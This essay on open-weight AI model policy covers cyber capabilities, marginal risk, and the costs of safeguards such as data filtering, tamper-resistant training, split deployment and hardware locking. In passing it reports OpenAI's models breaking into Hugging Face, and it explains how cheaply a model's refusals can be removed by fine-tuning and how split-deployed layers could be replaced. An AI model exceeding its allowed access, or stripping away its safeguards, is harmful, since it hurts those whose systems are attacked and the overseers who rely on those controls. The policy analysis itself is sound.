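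Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. This matters more as open models become more capable, and they are catching up with closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated company networks, it matched one released just under seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used fewer of those tests. The gap between open and closed models had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

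CAISI rates GLM-5.2's hacking ability at the same level as AISI does, and its overall ability about six months behind the frontier. GLM-5.3 followed in August. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it scored slightly higher than Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding and confirming software flaws (84.5 percent to 83.8 percent), but much lower at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4 percent to 78 percent).

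AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations in April 2026, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Less than five months later, anyone could download a model with a similar ability to build complete exploits. Some of those vulnerabilities had probably not been fixed by then.

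There is also evidence of actual misuse. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that on 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of "a marked rise" in attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they weren't new in kind, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

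The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, which suggests the release may have contributed. But the centre named both open models and resold access, and it didn't say how many attacks depended on each. If open models had been closed off, attackers would still have had the resold accounts.

Other warnings are mainly about what could happen next. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects attackers to use open models to privately find unknown flaws and to run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision. Anthropic tested open-weight models on simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks. They usually performed better than its mid-range Sonnet models and worse than its Mythos models, a level of performance Anthropic still considers concerning.

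### Does the test of marginal risk still favour openness?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that many warnings about open models did not consider marginal risk, the harm that open models add beyond what closed models and other existing tools already allow. Decisions about publishing weights should depend on this added harm. For example, an open model that can write convincing phishing emails may add little risk, because criminals could already write such emails or get a closed model to do it.

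In this test, the analyst first specifies the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have. The analyst then asks how much of this harm happens without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. Next, the analyst gathers evidence of what open models add and estimates how easily people could defend against the addition. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions behind the result so that others can dispute them.

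"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) assesses the marginal risk of open models for two threats. It judges the risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders can use the same models. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, it finds a considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. The second finding is supported by what happened later when Civitai banned models that imitated real people and users moved thousands of them to Hugging Face.

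The finding on software flaws is from before any model could build a complete exploit by itself, so it needs revisiting. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. For an attacker without resold access, the alternatives to GLM-5.3 are weaker or better guarded, so GLM-5.3 offers some advantage. Low prices also help attackers. At the prices AISI recorded, $1,000 pays for 80 tasks with Opus 4.5 and about 3,600 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

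People disagree about how much harm this causes. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that even a leak of Mythos in April would have led to more incidents and sped up existing trends, without suddenly changing the kind of risk. He pointed out that more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public sign of disaster. Afterwards, a wave of serious vulnerabilities was disclosed in widely used software, which people in the industry called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it and that "fine" may have been the wrong word.

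His best evidence is an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. The result is serious, but finding the flaw is only one of several steps, and an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. A wave of disclosures is ambiguous evidence for either side, because defenders who find and report flaws also produce one.

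Marginal risk is still the right test, but its results for cybersecurity, which were reassuring in 2024, no longer are. The test still supports publishing a model that is weaker than what anyone can already download, as OpenAI argued for gpt-oss in biology. It gives much less support for publishing the first open model to reach a new level of ability, and a series of releases that each add little risk can still add up to a large increase.

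If the good practice that the National Cyber Security Centre advises stops nearly all the attacks, the added risk falls mostly on organisations that don't follow it, such as a small clinic with old software and no security staff. These organisations gain the least from open models and had no say in their release.

### What each safeguard costs, and who pays

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data adds less than 1 percent to a developer's computing costs. The greater burden falls on people who need the missing knowledge, such as a laboratory that studies a pathogen in order to treat it. The laboratory can train the knowledge back in, which costs about $50 for a small protein model. An attacker can do the same, so the less a filter burdens honest specialists, the less it protects against dishonest ones.

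Most other users lose very little. The retailer can still run a filtered model offline, retrain it and keep its customers' messages private. But almost everyone would lose something if cybersecurity knowledge were filtered out, because the same knowledge makes a model good at programming.

Tamper-resistant training has greater drawbacks for the fine-tuner. TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 10 points before any third party had fine-tuned it. A defence that works by making further training fail can also make harmless training fail, because the training software receives only examples and a loss, with no information about the fine-tuner's intentions. It might even prevent a deployer from repairing a model's refusals. Developers that harden a model should therefore report how well it still learns ordinary tasks, as well as how long it resists harmful ones.

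A government could require every deployer to run a filter. Businesses would pay for the extra computing, and customers would wait longer for answers. If the filter were a moderation service, its operator would also see the messages. False alarms would most affect people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as a security team whose scan is flagged. That team can now switch to an open model without the filter. If the law required the filter on every model, the team would lose that option, while an attacker running a private copy would ignore the law.

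A provenance record takes about as long to write for a small developer as for a large one. Two days of paperwork adds little to six months of training, but a hobbyist may have spent less time than that on the fine-tuning itself. Some hobbyists would stop publishing, and others would publish without the record. Training software could reduce this burden by automatically saving the parent model's name and hash, the settings and a hash of the dataset. It couldn't determine where the text came from or whether the fine-tuner had a right to use it, so people would still have to record that themselves. Large developers worry more about copyright lawsuits.

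### Releasing weights later, or only in part

Developers can also limit what they release. They can keep a model on their own servers, publish it in stages, publish only some of its weights, or lock the weights to particular chips.

| Form of release | Does it work offline? | Can users retrain it freely? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted only | No | No, only through the developer's service | Yes |
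| Staged release | After the last stage | After the last stage | Only before the last stage |
| Split deployment | No | Only the published part | Yes, until someone replaces the missing part |
| Hardware locking | Only if the chip doesn't need to check in | Only as far as the lock allows | Only if the chip has to check in |

**Hosting.** Toh and Jain propose three tiers of models and would reserve hosting for the most capable. Models for learning would have open weights and deliberately limited abilities. Models for research and business would be open or restricted depending on their capability. The strongest models would be available only to vetted organisations through a monitored service. Each model would be given a tier for its capability, autonomy, field of use and intended purpose, and the highest of the four would apply. They would prefer an independent body to make these decisions.

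This would preserve openness for a furniture shop. A foreign hospital or a university that needs a leading model would lose more, because each would depend on a provider and that provider's government. The boundary between tiers would also be hard to enforce. If open models keep matching the best closed models within about half a year, the body would have to persuade developers in every country to keep their best models off download sites.

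In a **staged release**, a developer publishes a model to a small group first and widens access over time, or publishes smaller versions before larger ones. OpenAI released GPT-2 in order of size in 2019, with the largest version coming nine months after the smallest. Z.ai gave selected partners access to GLM-5.3 while it held back the weights for about two weeks. It also planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

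Staging helps only if the developer is willing to stop after a bad result or if defenders use the time, and two weeks is short for either. Once the last stage is over, a staged release is as irreversible as any other. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking models.

In **split deployment**, the developer publishes most of a model's layers and keeps the rest on its own server. The user's computer runs the first layers and sends their output to the server, which runs the missing layers and sends back their output. The developer can then refuse service to someone who misuses the model.

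This exchange must happen for every token, because each token depends on the one before. If one exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a 500-token answer takes an extra 25 seconds. The exchange also reduces privacy, because the numbers encode the user's text and the developer may be able to reconstruct much of it. Retraining the published layers changes the numbers they send, so the hidden layers may no longer process them properly, much as an activation monitor can stop working after fine-tuning.

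The security is also uncertain, because a user can record what the server receives and returns, then train substitute layers on those records. Keeping more layers on the server makes this harder but makes the download less useful, until the developer is in effect running a hosted model.

**Hardware locking.** A developer can encrypt the weights so that only a protected area of an approved chip can decrypt them. The developer sends the key only after checking the chip's hardware and software through a process called attestation. The chip could then block a model that has been modified or lacks its filter. Gomes proposes a looser version in which anyone may have the weights, but chips record training runs and limit large jobs that haven't passed attestation.

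A lock has to withstand attackers who own the hardware and can take it apart, and researchers have extracted secrets from several generations of protected chip areas. Anyone who extracts the decrypted weights can share them with everyone else. The lock also doesn't cover older chips or models already released unencrypted.

Gomes's chip-enforced limit on large jobs also has a weakness that he criticises in the EU's computing thresholds. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computation, so a limit high enough to let the retailer train on its conversations about sofas will also let an attacker train on ten harmful examples. The limit could still help against large-scale misuse, such as a service that runs thousands of copies of a model for criminals.

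Locking would burden chip owners and poorer countries. Gomes values open weights because poorer countries can run them on ordinary servers, but a lock that requires new chips would rule this out. Whoever approves the chips would also gain power over everyone who uses them. Gomes acknowledges problems with old hardware, large-scale attestation and civil liberties, and suggests an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's.

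### Do shared safety tools give a developer power over its rivals?

If many deployers of Qwen or Llama relied on OpenAI's free moderation service, OpenAI would decide what those models could say to customers. It could also learn what customers ask about, change its categories without consulting anyone, or start charging. Even a well-intentioned policy could do harm, since a mistake in it would affect many competing products at once.

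The usual argument for open guard models is that deployers don't have to depend on the company that made the guard. A deployer that downloads gpt-oss-safeguard can write its own policy, keep messages on its own server, and continue using the guard if OpenAI stops supporting it. It can also switch to another company's guard.

This reply addresses the concerns about surveillance and withdrawal, but only partly the one about influence. How a guard applies a vague rule still depends on its training, usually on data that outsiders can't see. Deployers can test for this by comparing several guards on their own messages. Some filters are also hard to replace. For example, few organisations could legally collect the images needed to train a classifier for child abuse material.

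The objection would become much stronger if a law or a large host required one company's guard. The guard's developer would then set rules for its competitors, even if anyone could download the guard. A regulator could avoid this by setting a standard for how much harm a guard must catch and how many harmless requests it may block. Deployers could then choose any guard that meets the standard.

### Who wants what

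More than 270 companies and organisations, by Microsoft's count, signed its open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter argues that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and let many people find and fix faults. It also concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its best reply is that closed models fail too, sometimes where outsiders can't see it, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The break-in at Hugging Face that month by OpenAI's models is a good example, but it also shows the advantage of control, since OpenAI could pause its models afterwards.

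The signatories include OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed, so the debate isn't simply between open and closed companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nevertheless warned in August about open-weight models with near-state-of-the-art hacking skills. Anthropic didn't sign. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, presents Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the leading advocate of caution and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as his main opponent.

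Anthropic's strongest argument is that defenders can have powerful models without attackers getting them, as its programme for selected organisations showed. Z.ai replies that such programmes leave out small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

Each side suspects the other's motives. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* accuses closed-model companies of lobbying to hold back their open competitors. Lawfare repeats an Axios report in which one unnamed source said that leading labs or their allies ask the Trump administration for a ban every three to five months. That is thin evidence, though the labs' commercial interest is obvious. Some companies also profit from openness. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent chips to them. These interests are a reason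 to check each side's figures, but they don't show which side is right.

Government safety institutes have mostly avoided choosing a side. AISI says that the benefits of open models are real and that the risk of misuse from highly capable ones is irreversible, and it recommends combining several imperfect safeguards. It also advises defenders to prepare now, which makes sense whether or not anyone restricts open models.

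Among academics, Toh and Jain would keep frontier weights private, while Gomes argues that restriction without a supervised alternative may move risk elsewhere. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but not that total risk rises, because a restriction that some people evade can still stop many others.

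Elizabeth Seger has raised both concerns. She and her colleagues earlier recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable models, as Toh and Jain recount. In the MIT Technology Review article, she called preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. The two views are compatible if developers decide how openly to release a model based on how capable it is. But such a policy binds only developers who agree to it. If American companies stopped publishing strong models, the furniture retailer would probably rent a closed one, and an attacker would download a model from a company that hadn't stopped.
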